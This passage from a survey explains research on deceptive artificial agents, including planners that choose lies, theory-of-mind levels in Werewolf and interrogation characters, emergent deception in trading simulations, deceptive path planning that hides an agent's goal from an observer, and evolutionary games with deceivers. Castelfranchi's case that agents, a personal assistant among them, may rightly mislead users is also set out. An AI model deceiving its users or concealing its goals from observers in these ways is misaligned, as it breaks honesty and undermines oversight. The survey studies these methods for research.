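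The test for a lie should depend on what the hearer believes, but it checks whether the argument for $p$ is acceptable alongside everything the *speaker* believes, including the evidence that $p$ is false. The dealer has never seen the buyer's bank account, so a poor excuse might convince him even if it fails the test. The test also leaves out anything the dealer knows but has not mentioned. If he has already spoken to the bank, the story about the loan will not convince him, even if it fits the rest of the conversation.

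### Choosing a lie about the Renault

The designs use different information about the hearer, so they would guide a car dealer in different ways.

| Design | What it uses about the hearer | How it settles on a lie |
|---|---|---|
| GOLEM | Abilities, personality, goals and plans | The lie must serve a goal that conflicts with another agent's |
| Mouth of Truth | Probabilities modelled on the Sender's own | Considers a message's impact, plausibility, informativity and safety |
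| Sklar and colleagues | Public commitments and the lies already told to that hearer | Requires supporting reasons but has no rule for choosing among lies |

A dealer modeled on GOLEM who wanted to sell the unsafe Renault would first ask why the buyer was hesitating. If the reason was safety, the dealer could use a network to compare an outright claim that the car is safe with a claim about new brakes. It could then check a record of its past lies to see whether either claim contradicted something it had already told this buyer. These steps are compatible, but none of the designs described here carries out all of them.

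Sklar and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from experience how hard true and false claims are to justify, and invent an argument when that is easier than finding a real one. They add that a lie may be easier only in the short term, since it can contradict something the agent needs to say later. They had not yet implemented their framework, and they left open what an agent should base its lies on.

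### Castelfranchi's artificial liars

Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on GOLEM and the 2003 simulator, thought deceptive agents would spread well beyond research. In *Artificial liars* (2000), he argued that computers would deliberately deceive people and one another, sometimes for malicious reasons but also for people's benefit. His conference abstract *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* makes the same argument and gives examples of agents that would have good reasons to deceive.

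A database that holds confidential information may need to give an unauthorised user a false answer and a cover story, because a flat refusal can show that there is something to hide. Someone who uses an agent to bid in an online auction doesn't want it to reveal their maximum price if it could get the item for less. A personal assistant might also mislead its user for the user's own good, as a doctor may say little about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient.

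In each of these examples, an agent has a task that depends on what someone else believes, and a false belief would serve the task better than a true one. An agent that can plan changes to other agents' beliefs then has a reason to deceive, even if nobody gave it deception as a goal. Agent A lied about the large block for this reason.

The auction is the weakest support for the word "necessarily" in Castelfranchi's title. A low bid need not be a lie, since the bidder isn't claiming to value the item at only that amount. Auction rules can also remove the reason to bid low. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who values a painting at $1,000 should bid $1,000. If the next bid is $800, she pays $800 with any winning bid, so bidding less than $1,000 only risks losing the painting. Castelfranchi asked whether protocols could reduce the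 incentive to lie. They might do so in markets, but they would not help with the database, whose owner wants it to deceive.

Some philosophers would deny that any of these machines lies. In *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, Castro (2021) argues that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot represent the self-knowledge that it is lying. The set $J$ records which false statements an agent has told to whom, but Castro could reply that such a record is not self-knowledge. Even if he is right, Castelfranchi's database still gives its user a false belief, as it was built to do.

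A more serious objection to Castelfranchi is that the reasons to deceive belong to people. A commentator quoted by Science Media Centre Spain made this point about other deceptive AI systems, arguing that whoever gives a system its goals is part of the system. The objection fits most of Castelfranchi's examples, such as the database that protects its owner's secrets and the bidding agent that saves its owner money.

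The objection is right about where the goals come from, but an agent can still work out for itself that deception would serve them. The designer of a secure database may write the cover story in advance and know what false answer the database will give. In the blocks example, however, the programmer could supply A's goal, its dislike of work and its model of B without thinking of the claim that A cannot lift the block. The programmer would still be responsible for building an agent that could lie, but might not know which lies it would tell until it met an agent like B.

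## How many levels of mind-reading a deceiver needs

The agents in GOLEM could not reason about other agents' reasoning, an ability that researchers describe in levels. A dealer with no model of the buyer has only its own beliefs, such as the belief that the BMW has been in a crash. At level one, it also has beliefs about what the buyer believes, for instance that the buyer knows nothing about the crash. At level two, it also has beliefs about what the buyer thinks the dealer believes. The Jason dealer needed only level one to sell the Renault.

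The extra level matters when a lie concerns the liar's own knowledge. Suppose the buyer has just watched the dealer read the BMW's repair file, and asks whether the car has ever been in a crash. If the dealer claims not to know, the buyer will realise that it is hiding something, because the buyer believes that the dealer knows the answer. To a level-one dealer this lie looks safe, since the buyer has no view on the crash and will still have none afterwards. A level-two dealer can foresee the problem because its model of the buyer includes the buyer's belief about what the dealer knows. It can then choose a lie that fits this belief, such as saying that the file shows no crash.

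### Werewolves with one level and with two

Dias and colleagues designed virtual characters that can nest such models to any depth. They built the characters for MIXER, a game that teaches children aged 9 to 11 that people who play by different rules are not necessarily cheating. Children begin to develop a second level of theory of mind at around six, so the researchers wanted their characters to manage two levels as well.

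The characters play a simplified version of the party game Werewolf, also known as Mafia. One of five players is secretly the werewolf, and the other four, the victims, try to work out who it is. In each round, every player accuses another, the group excludes the player it agrees on, and that player reveals their identity. The werewolf wins if it survives until only one victim remains.

Each character stores its own beliefs and, for every other player, a simplified copy of itself that holds what that player believes. Each copy contains further copies, so the number of models grows quickly. With $m$ other players and $k$ levels, a character needs

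$$m + m^2 + \dots + m^k$$

models. In a group of three, that makes 6 models for two levels, 14 for three and 30 for four. In the five-player game, two levels take 20 models and three would take 84. More models mean a slower character, which is one reason Dias and colleagues kept to two levels.

After an event, a character updates its models by working out who noticed the event and who could see whom. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all hear an accusation, but Ben cannot see Cal. Ann adds the accusation to her own beliefs and to her models of Ben and Cal. She does not add it to her model of what Ben thinks Cal believes, because Ben does not know that Cal heard it. Programmers write special rules for events such as a whisper, which only one player hears.

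The character then applies its own rules of inference inside every model, on the assumption that the others reason as it does. In Werewolf, the rules are roughly these:

- A player suspects anyone whom an unsuspected player accuses.
- A player stops suspecting anyone who accuses one of its own suspects.
- When a victim leaves the game, the others suspect the players who accused that victim.
- An accuser suspects the player it accuses, and that player suspects the accuser in return.

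The character plans a lie as it plans any other act, by searching for actions that would achieve a goal, but here the goal describes someone else's beliefs. For example, the werewolf might adopt the goal `Ann:Suspects(Cal)`, meaning that Ann suspects Cal. If Ann does not suspect the werewolf, the rules imply that she will suspect anyone it accuses, so the werewolf accuses Cal.

Dias and colleagues gave their one-level werewolf two strategies, eliminating victims who suspect it and directing suspicion at victims nobody has accused yet. Both draw attention to the werewolf. If it accuses Cal, Cal will suspect it, and if the group excludes Cal and he turns out to be innocent, the others will suspect it too. The two-level werewolf tries to avoid attention by appearing to share suspicions that others already hold. If Ann suspects Ben, it adopts the goal `Ann:werewolf:Suspects(Ben)`, meaning that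 Ann should think the werewolf suspects Ben, so it accuses Ben too. When Ben turns out to be innocent, Ann is as much to blame as the werewolf.

Each version of the werewolf played ten games against one-level victims. The one-level werewolf lost every game, while the two-level werewolf won twice and lasted 0.6 rounds longer on average. Twenty games are too few to show much. If the two versions were equally good and two of the twenty games ended in a win, both wins would go to the two-level werewolf 24% of the time.

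The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of strategy. Dias, Reis and Paiva explained in *Lie to Me* (2013) that both werewolves know the victims' rules and can simulate whom each victim suspects. The one-level werewolf could have worked out that accusing Ben would stop Ann from suspecting it, without any model of what Ann thinks it believes. But the researchers gave the one-level werewolf more aggressive goals. The two-level werewolf may have lasted longer only because lying low is a better strategy.

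### What the viewers thought of the liar

Dias and colleagues also recruited 60 people online, 55 of them aged 19 to 25, and randomly assigned each to watch a video of one version. The participants tried to work out who was lying, then rated statements from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree). The table gives the main differences. It shows the effect size $r$ without its sign, and a value of about 0.5 counts as large.

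| Statement or quality | Rating of the two-level version | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game is interesting | Higher | < 0.05 | 0.26 |
| I would play a game like this | Higher | < 0.05 | 0.29 |
| It is easy to win as a victim | Lower | < 0.05 | Not reported |
| Players behaved predictably | Higher | < 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Players are easily deceived | Higher | < 0.001 | 0.48 |
| The liar is affected by others' actions | Higher | < 0.001 | 0.47 |
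| How well the liar played, and its intelligence | Higher | < 0.001 | 0.50 |
| The liar managed to deceive the others | Higher | < 0.001 | 0.52 |

Participants also thought it was easier to win as the werewolf in the two-level version, but the paper gives the p-value as below 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05.

The choice of videos weakens these results. For each version of the werewolf, the researchers showed participants the game in which it lasted longest. The two-level werewolf must have won its game, whereas the one-level werewolf never won any. Participants may have rated the two-level liar as cleverer and more deceptive because they saw it succeed. The study also used only one video of each version, so the difference in ratings might not hold for other games by the same werewolves.

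### A suspect with a second story

A suspect under questioning has to keep a whole story consistent, whereas a werewolf's lie is a single name. Rato, Ravenet and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Misleading the User*, built a virtual suspect for an interrogation game. Its memory stores events, each with details such as a time, a place and the people present. Each event is also labelled by whether it really happened and has a percentage, set by the story's author, for how compromising it is. The suspect never changes the true story, but keeps a separate, altered version for each interrogator, along with a record of what it thinks that interrogator knows.

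A player might ask who was with the suspect before the murder, when the true answer is the murderer. The suspect can tell the truth, hide the compromising part or lie. If it lies, it can alter the event, replace a person or place throughout the story, or copy the event and change the compromising details in the copy. It ranks replacements by how compromising they are, how well they fit the context and whether the interrogator already knows about them. Here the suspect doesn't know what the interrogator knows, so it copies the event and names a less incriminating companion. The story's author doesn't have to write any of the false versions.

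This is level-one modelling. The suspect tracks what the interrogator knows about the events, but not what the interrogator thinks the suspect knows. It could therefore make the same mistake as the dealer with the repair file and leave out something that the interrogator knows it must remember. In a preliminary experiment, the suspect's behaviour differed significantly depending on how players questioned it, but Rato and colleagues give no figures. This suggests that the suspect adapts to its questioner, but it isn't evidence that the suspect succeeds in deceiving players.

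### Where further levels stop paying

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulates agents with up to four levels of mind-reading in competitive games to find out how much each level adds. The simulations were meant to test the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that social reasoning evolved because it helped individuals manipulate one another. The simplest agent, called "zero-order", predicts an opponent's next move from her past moves and attributes no beliefs to her. The first and second orders correspond to levels one and two in Werewolf.

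Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors have both mostly played paper. The agents would reason as follows.

| Agent | Prediction | Its own move |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | She usually plays paper, so she will play it again | Scissors |
| First-order | She expects paper from me, so she will play scissors | Rock |
| Second-order | She thinks I expect paper from her and will play scissors, so she will play rock | Paper |

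An agent doesn't know how deeply its opponent reasons, so it combines the predictions according to its confidence in each. If it has confidence $c$ in a first-order prediction $\hat{a}$, and its record of past moves gives a move $a$ the probability $b(a)$, the combined probability is

$$b'(a) = \begin{cases}(1-c)\,b(a) + c & \text{if } a = \hat{a}\\ (1-c)\,b(a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In one of the paper's examples, past moves suggest a 50% chance that the opponent will play rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. From this alone, the agent would play paper. However, its first-order model predicts that the opponent will play paper, with a confidence of 0.9. The combined probabilities are 5% for rock, 93% for paper and 2% for scissors, so the agent plays scissors.

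After each game, the agent lowers its confidence in any level of theory of mind that predicted wrongly. It raises its confidence in a level that predicted correctly, unless a lower level made the same prediction. A learning speed between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the agent gives to the latest game.

De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent against one that reasoned one level less deeply, at many combinations of learning speeds. The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two five-move variants of it, and Limited Bidding. In Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses each token once, and the higher token wins the round, so players have to plan ahead. The scores for Limited Bidding below run from −1 to 1.

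| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First-order against zero-order | Ahead on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Ahead on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second-order against first-order | Ahead, by slightly less | Ahead if above 0.12; average score 0.13 lower than in the match above |
| Third-order against second-order | Slightly ahead, but can lose to a slow learner | Barely ahead; scores above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
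| Fourth-order against third-order | No advantage; the faster learner wins | No advantage |

The gains from deeper reasoning also shrank in a variant of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, so the small number of moves in the original game may not be the reason. In the other variant, where two moves beat each move, opponents were harder to predict, and second-order agents that learned slowly lost to first-order ones.

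The third level adds little because a second-order opponent keeps changing strategy, which makes it hard to exploit. It cannot model a third-order agent, so all its predictions fail, and it loses confidence in its models and goes back to relying on past moves. When the third-order agent adapts to this, the second-order agent recognises the new behaviour and changes strategy again.

These agents predict their opponent's moves but do not try to deceive. Each one chooses the move that should score best against the move it expects, and none would play paper several times to create an expectation it could exploit later. The results therefore show diminishing returns from using deeper models for prediction, and the returns from using them for deception could be different. Deeper models may also be an inefficient use of memory. In rock-paper-scissors, de Weerd and colleagues found that remembering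 more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than modelling the opponent's mind, although this was not true of Limited Bidding.

### Deception without an instruction to deceive

An agent that plans further ahead can choose an action for what it will lead someone else to believe. One framework for this is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or IPOMDP. The agent assigns probabilities to the other agent's preferences and beliefs, then looks for the actions that will bring it the most reward over time. Roughly, it values an action as

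$$\text{reward now} + \gamma \times \text{best later reward, given what the other agent will then believe}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. If a false belief in the other agent leads to enough later reward, the calculation will favour creating it.

Schulz, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, simulated a trade in which a seller observes what a buyer does and tries to infer what the buyer likes. Both have nested models and care only about their own reward. Savvy buyers learned to act in ways that revealed less about their preferences, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore the buyers' signals.

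The researchers measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In an invented example, a buyer is equally likely to prefer apples or oranges, and the seller sees which fruit the buyer takes.

| What the buyer takes | Mutual information | A seller who takes the choice at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite | 1 bit | Is always right |
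| The favourite three times in four | 0.19 bits | Is right 75% of the time |
| Either fruit at random | 0 bits | Is right half the time |
| Always the other fruit | 1 bit | Is always wrong |

The last row shows that mutual information measures concealment better than deception. The buyer who always takes the fruit it likes less completely deceives a trusting seller, but a seller who knows the trick can infer the buyer's preference perfectly. The table also shows why sellers need both responses, since a seller should reinterpret a reversed signal but ignore a random one.

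In a summary of an earlier version of *A (dis-) information theory of revealed and unrevealed preferences*, Alon (2022) wrote that agents with higher levels of theory of mind came to dismiss others' behaviour as "cheap-talk". In *Between prudence and paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated agents of different depths and found that those with too sophisticated a theory of mind became paranoid, losing both trust and reward. An unnecessary level did harm in these simulations, while in the competitive games it brought little benefit.

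### Noticing a deeper opponent

A victim could try to defend itself by modelling one more level, but the deceiver could then do the same, and both would need more computation each time. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, proposed a defence that needs less computation, in which an agent that models fewer levels than its opponent notices that the opponent's behaviour does not match any type it knows.

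Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if it refuses. The receiver assumes that the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers. The other two are self-interested, with one wanting to keep at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. A self-interested sender may offer more after a refusal, so the receiver can benefit from refusing its low offers. Refusing cannot influence a random sender, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

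The deceiver is a self-interested sender that also models what the receiver believes about it. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes the offers are random. The deceiver then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the deceiver keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on how much it wants to keep.

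Alon and colleagues place the simple senders in this game at depth −1, the receiver at 0 and the deceiver at 1, so the deceiver is only one step deeper than its victim. Their definition of deception requires such a gap, so shallower agents are vulnerable partly by definition. They also count a receiver as deceptive when it rejects offers to get a simple self-interested sender to offer more. That is better described as hard bargaining, because the simple sender has no model of the receiver that could be wrong.

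The receiver defends itself with two checks, which it repeats every round for each type of sender it knows. One compares the pattern of offers with what that type would produce. A random sender should make each of the 11 possible offers about equally often. For a sender whose offers depend on earlier rounds, the receiver simulates 200 sequences and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones, so the receiver becomes suspicious if the real offers compress much more or much less than the simulated ones.

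The other check compares the receiver's total earnings with the totals it would expect from that type. A parameter ω sets the acceptable range. If ω is 0.1, the check fails when the total is among the lowest or highest 10% of simulated totals.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it refuses all further offers. Refusing costs the receiver money too, but the threat is credible because a deceiver that can simulate the receiver knows when the refusals would begin. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead plays as if its opponent will do whatever harms the receiver most.

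A rough calculation shows how much the earnings check restrains the deceiver. A random sender offers half the money on average, so a receiver that accepts everything should earn about 6 units in 12 rounds. With ω at 0.1, a sender passes as random to the end only if the receiver's final total is between about 4.6 and 7.4. A deceiver that offered 0.5 once and 0.1 in the other 11 rounds would pay only 1.6, so to pass it has to pay at least 4.6 or so, nearly three times as much.

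In the simulations, the deceiver still pretended to be random, but it varied its offers more and paid more. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against the deceiver that wanted to keep only a tenth, the best settings doubled the receiver's average from 0.1 to 0.2 of a unit per round. Against the one that wanted to keep half, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only at the most lenient setting. At the other settings, the deceiver soon triggered the refusals, and both players earned little.

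The checks also wrongly reject honest senders. Against a sender whose offers really were random, even lenient settings reduced the receiver's average from about 0.5 to 0.4, and under strict settings the receiver almost always ended up refusing everything. Because of how the range works, a single earnings check wrongly rejects 20% of random senders with ω at 0.1 and 60% with ω at 0.3. These errors accumulate because the receiver checks again in every round and never readmits a type it has ruled out. If it gains about 0.1 per round from a deceiver and loses about 0.1 to a false alarm, the defence is worthwhile only if deceivers are at least about as common as random senders.

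Bridewell and Isaac's physician looked for an ulterior motive before she stopped believing her patient. This receiver can protect itself without knowing what the sender wants, but it can't tell a deceiver from an honest sender who behaves unusually. Unless the programmer removes the upper limit on earnings, a sender who is far more generous than expected will also fail the check, and the receiver will start refusing its money.

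## Deceiving by action instead of speech

The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game misled the receiver through the size of its offers, without making any claim about itself. An agent can do this whenever someone tries to work out its goal from its behaviour, a task known as goal recognition. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) give the example of a convoy escorting an important person to one of five possible destinations. An observer watches the convoy and will send an assassin once she knows where it is going, so the convoy needs a route that hides its destination for as long as possible.

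The deceiver needs a model of how the observer infers goals so that it can predict what she would conclude from each possible move, much as the dealer tried out each answer on its model of the buyer. It then has two strategies, which Masters and Sardina take from Bell and Whaley's general theory of deception. In *simulation*, or showing the false, the agent makes a false goal look more likely than its real one. (Simulation here does not mean simulating another mind.) In *dissimulation*, or hiding the real, the agent keeps its real goal from standing out among the others.

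### Three routes across a grid

Masters and Sardina's observer assumes that the agent takes a cheap route to its goal. For each possible goal $g$, she compares the cheapest cost of reaching it from the agent's current location $n$ with the cheapest cost from the start $s$:

$$\mathrm{costdif}(s,g,n) = \mathrm{optc}(n,g) - \mathrm{optc}(s,g)$$

The lower this difference, the more likely the goal. The path that led to $n$ does not matter.

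In an invented example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a five-by-five grid, starting in the middle of the bottom row. Its real goal is the top right corner and the decoy is the top left corner, each six steps away. The observer initially considers them equally likely and gives each a weight of 1. A goal's weight halves with each step the agent moves away from it and doubles with each step closer. If the agent first steps left, the real goal is seven steps away and the decoy five, so their weights become ½ and 2. The real goal's probability is then 0.5/2.5, or 20%. The table shows this probability after each step of three routes.

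| Step | Direct: right twice, then up | Dissimulation: up, then right twice | Simulation: left twice, up to the decoy, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% | 6% |
| 6 | Arrives | Arrives | 6% (at the decoy) |
| 7 | | | 20% |
| 8 | | | 50% |
| 9 | | | 80% |
| 10 | | | Arrives |

Dissimulation adds no steps here, because the route up the middle is also a shortest route to the real goal. Simulation takes four extra steps, but the observer favours the wrong goal for seven steps.

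Both deceptive routes stop working in the middle of the top row, two steps from the real goal. Masters and Sardina call this the last deceptive point, counting an even chance as deceptive. They also work out how close to the goal it can be. Let $a$ be the distance from the start to the real goal, $b$ the distance from the start to the decoy, and $c$ the distance between the two goals. At a tipping point $\beta$ steps from the real goal on the way to the decoy, the two cost differences are equal, so $\beta - a = (c-\beta) - b$, which gives

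$$\beta = \frac{c + a - b}{2} = \frac{4+6-6}{2} = 2$$

Within this radius, the observer considers the real goal the most likely, whatever route the agent takes. If there are several decoys, the smallest $\beta$ determines the radius.

On the simulation route, a human observer can rule out the decoy once the agent moves past it, with three steps still to go. The formula does not capture this because it does not include the path taken. On the dissimulation route, she learns the goal only when the agent turns right, one step before it arrives. The longer simulation route therefore gives her more warning, although she is confident of the wrong destination until the agent passes the decoy.

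### The price of a deceptive route

Masters and Sardina measured the trade-off between deception and cost on 50 problems, using maps from a standard set of video-game benchmarks with four possible goals each. The last two columns show how many routes were deceptive halfway and 99% of the way along the part before the radius.

| Route | Average cost | Extra cost | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
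|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | – | 40% | 12% |
| Simulation, by way of a decoy | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Dissimulation, straight to the last possible deceptive point | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring the decoy where there is a choice | 245.6 | 14% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding every location that gives the goal away | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding the revealing locations made every route fully deceptive and raised path cost by about one percentage point. The planner took over 700 times as long to find these routes as to find the other dissimulation routes, but it could save most of that time by calculating the probabilities for a map in advance.

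The 100% figures are weak evidence about human observers, since the observer in the test made nearly the same predictions as the one the planner used. They also measure only whether the real goal ranked first. A convoy that needs the assassin to wait in the wrong place might still find the 74% worth accepting.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) doesn't count ambiguity as deception. An observer who knows that the real goal is one of several has no false belief, so on their view she has not been deceived. This agrees with the definition of deception used for the car dealer, under which the route up the middle conceals the goal but doesn't deceive.

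Their score for a plan divides the share of its actions that are deceptive by the share of its cost that is extra. An action is deceptive if it does not belong to any lowest-cost plan for reaching the real goal from the current state. On the simulation route, only the two steps to the left are deceptive, because moving up the left edge also brings the agent closer to the real goal. The score is therefore (2/10) ÷ (4/10), or 0.5. On a plain grid like this one, every detour gets the same score, whether it is a brief feint or a trip to the decoy. Each deceptive step takes the agent one step further from its goal and takes another to undo, so the extra cost is always twice the number of deceptive steps.

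Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, score the observer's beliefs instead. For simulation, their planner charges the agent for each location it passes through:

$$1 + P(\text{real goal}) - P(\text{likeliest decoy})$$

The planner looks for the route with the lowest total. Using the probabilities from the grid, and without the discount sometimes applied to later locations, the direct route totals about 10.1 and the route up the middle 6.6. A route that goes one step left and then up that column takes eight steps and totals 5.6. The planner chooses this feint because the stronger false belief lowers the total by more than the two extra steps raise it.

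### How actions differ from messages

Unlike a Jason message, a step to the left carries no label such as `tell`. The observer may think the agent is heading for the decoy, avoiding an obstacle, or wandering aimlessly. The agent asserts nothing, so it cannot lie in the sense used so far. Simulation is closer to the estate agent's remark about the shining floor than to a lie.

In the 2019 model, saying that the BMW is safe takes the dealer no more effort than saying that it isn't. A deceptive route takes extra time or fuel, which helps to make it convincing, because an observer who expects efficiency sees no reason to go left except to reach a goal there. An agent without time or fuel to spare can't deceive in this way. Savas and colleagues planned a drive through Manhattan using real travel times, and required the driver to arrive on time with a probability of 0.8. The planner chose a shortest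 route when the driver had 30 minutes, and a detour towards the decoy when the driver had 40.

A detour meant to deceive can be wasted if the deceiver has the wrong model of the observer. Savas and colleagues model the observer with a parameter for how much efficiency she expects from the agent. If she expects none, she considers all goals equally likely whatever the agent does, and a planner that knows this sends the agent straight to its goal. A planner that wrongly thought she expected efficiency would still send the agent on a detour, which wouldn't change her beliefs. The researchers assume that the agent knows the parameter and leave the effect of errors to future work.

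They tested their routes on people. In one study, 320 people recruited online each saw part of a single route through a small grid and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. The planner's routes produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest route. In another study, with 240 people and four possible goals, the planner also did significantly better than Masters and Sardina's simulation strategy. That strategy heads for the decoy nearest the real goal, and in this grid its route was the same as the shortest path. These results suggest that people infer goals roughly as the model predicts, at least when they see an agent only once and cannot learn its habits.

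An agent can also deceive without a detailed model of the observer. Price and colleagues report that an earlier planner by Kulkarni and colleagues starts with the same plan whatever its goal and deviates only at the last possible moment. On the grid, the agent would always go up the middle first. The observer can learn nothing about the goal from these steps, however it reasons, provided that the agent would also take them if it were heading for the decoy.

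### Working backwards from the opponent's behaviour

All these planners count a deception as successful if it misleads the observer, but military deception usually aims to make an enemy do something. *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) proposes a planning model for simulated military operations that starts from the behaviour the deceiver wants from the enemy. The model builds on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which Boyd devised to describe how fighter pilots make decisions.

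Suppose an aircraft has to photograph a harbour guarded by one patrol plane. In this invented case, the stages would go as follows:

1. **Observe.** The agent combines what it perceives with its briefing, including its goal and what it knows about the patrol.
2. **Orient.** It imagines that the patrol is cooperative and asks what the patrol could do to let it reach the harbour, such as flying north or landing. Benke and colleagues call these permissive behaviours. It then works out which beliefs would lead to them. The patrol might fly north if it believed that an attack was coming from there. Finally, the agent looks for ways to create such a belief, called deceptive affordances. For example, the patrol's radar may be unable to distinguish a cheap drone from an aircraft.
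3. **Decide.** It plans to send a drone north and approach from the south.
4. **Act.** It carries out the plan, and replans if events diverge from it significantly.

The agent needs more information about its target than a path planner does. Besides how the patrol interprets what it sees, the agent needs to know how the patrol would act on each belief and where its sensors or reasoning fail. If the pilot had orders never to leave the harbour, the drone might convince him completely, but the mission would still fail because he would stay where he was.

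Benke and colleagues presented the model in a position paper, with no implementation, experiment or formula for scoring plans. They did not specify in detail how each stage would work, and they described discovering affordances automatically as a challenge for future work. So there is no evidence yet that an agent using the model would find good deceptions, or deceptions that a human planner had not thought of.

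They also suggest that the model makes a separate comparison of costs and benefits unnecessary, since the agent will choose a plan without costly deception if one can achieve its goal. This works if an honest plan is certain to succeed. If flying straight to the harbour works 60% of the time and the drone raises this to 80%, the agent has to decide whether the improvement justifies using a drone, and the model has no rule for making that decision.

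In *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators*, the same researchers (Benke, Miller and colleagues, 2023) later extracted sets of different plans from a search tree built by running a simulator many times. They score a plan by dividing the value of each action by that of the best action available at that point, then multiplying the ratios. A plan with one action worth 90% of the best and another worth 80% scores 0.72 if its other actions are the best available. A program could use such a method to list many permissive behaviours for the orient stage. However, the method handles only single-agent problems, which include no opponent to deceive.

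### Observers who intervene or learn

Some recent planners drop other simplifying assumptions. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer interfere with the agent's progress instead of only watching. The planner in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) keeps revising the routes of one or several agents as they move, but its observer is still passive and expects optimal routes.

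An observer who meets the same deceiver repeatedly is harder to fool. If an agent always goes left on its way to the right-hand corner, the observer will eventually learn to read a left turn as a sign of the right-hand goal. Masters and Sardina recognised this problem and assumed only one-time or first-time encounters.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested deceptive planners over 400 encounters with an observer that learns. The observer is a neural network first trained on honest routes. In each encounter, it sees the first 40% to 60% of a route and assigns probabilities to five possible goals. It then trains on the full route and the true goal. The planner from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) misled this observer fairly well at first, but its routes hardly varied, so they soon gave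 the goal away. A planner that adjusted after every encounter also became less effective, because it was always responding to the observer as it was before its latest update.

Cao and colleagues' planner also adjusts after every encounter, but every two encounters it changes the starting point for those adjustments to allow for how the observer is learning. Throughout the 400 encounters, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability against this planner than against any of the others, though the planner's routes were slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught this planner's agent least often, but they caught it more often as the observer gained experience, so the planner only slowed the loss of deception.

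After every encounter, the planner also receives the probabilities that the observer assigned to all five goals, an advantage few real deceivers would have. A convoy driver might at best find out where the assassin had waited, which would reveal her final guess but not how close she had come to choosing the right destination.

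## Simulated populations of deceivers and investigators

An observer who keeps meeting the same deceiver can learn its habits. In a population, agents can also copy whoever is doing well, so deception can spread without any agent becoming better at it. Modellers use evolutionary game theory to study this process. They list the available strategies, write a formula for what each one earns, and let agents switch to strategies that earn more.

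In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) used this method to ask whether deceivers can break down cooperation in a society that shares knowledge, and what kind of policing could restore it.

### A game for five players

The simulation is based on the public goods game. Five players each have one unit and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The pot is then tripled and divided equally among all five, including any who put nothing in.

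If everyone contributes, each player gets back 3 units, a profit of 2. If one player keeps her unit, the pot holds 4 units and everyone receives 2.4. The contributors make a profit of 1.4, while she makes 2.4. A player gets back only 0.6 of each unit she contributes, so keeping it always earns her more, but if all five players keep their units, nobody makes a profit.

In the study, the pot stands for shared knowledge and a contribution stands for truthful information. Agents choose among these strategies:

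| Strategy | Contributes? | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Yes | Pays a small tax to support punishers and interrogators |
| Defector | No | Withholds openly, so punishers can fine it |
| Loner | Stays out | Receives a fixed 0.3 |
| Peer-punisher | Yes | Pays for each defector it fines |
| Pool-punisher | Yes | Pays a fixed 0.7 in advance towards fining defectors |
| Deceiver | No | Passes for a cooperator, so only interrogators can penalise it |
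| Interrogator | Yes | Pays to investigate cooperators and deceivers, and penalises deceivers |
| Peer-hybrid or pool-hybrid | Yes | Interrogates, and also punishes defectors in the peer or pool manner |

After each game, an agent may compare its earnings with another agent's and copy the other's strategy. A common formula for the probability of copying is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(P_{\text{other}}-P_{\text{own}})}}$$

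where $P$ is what each agent earns and $s$ is the strength of imitation. If the other agent earns one unit more, the probability is 73% when $s$ is 1 and almost 100% when $s$ is 1,000. Agents also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which allows a strategy that has died out to return.

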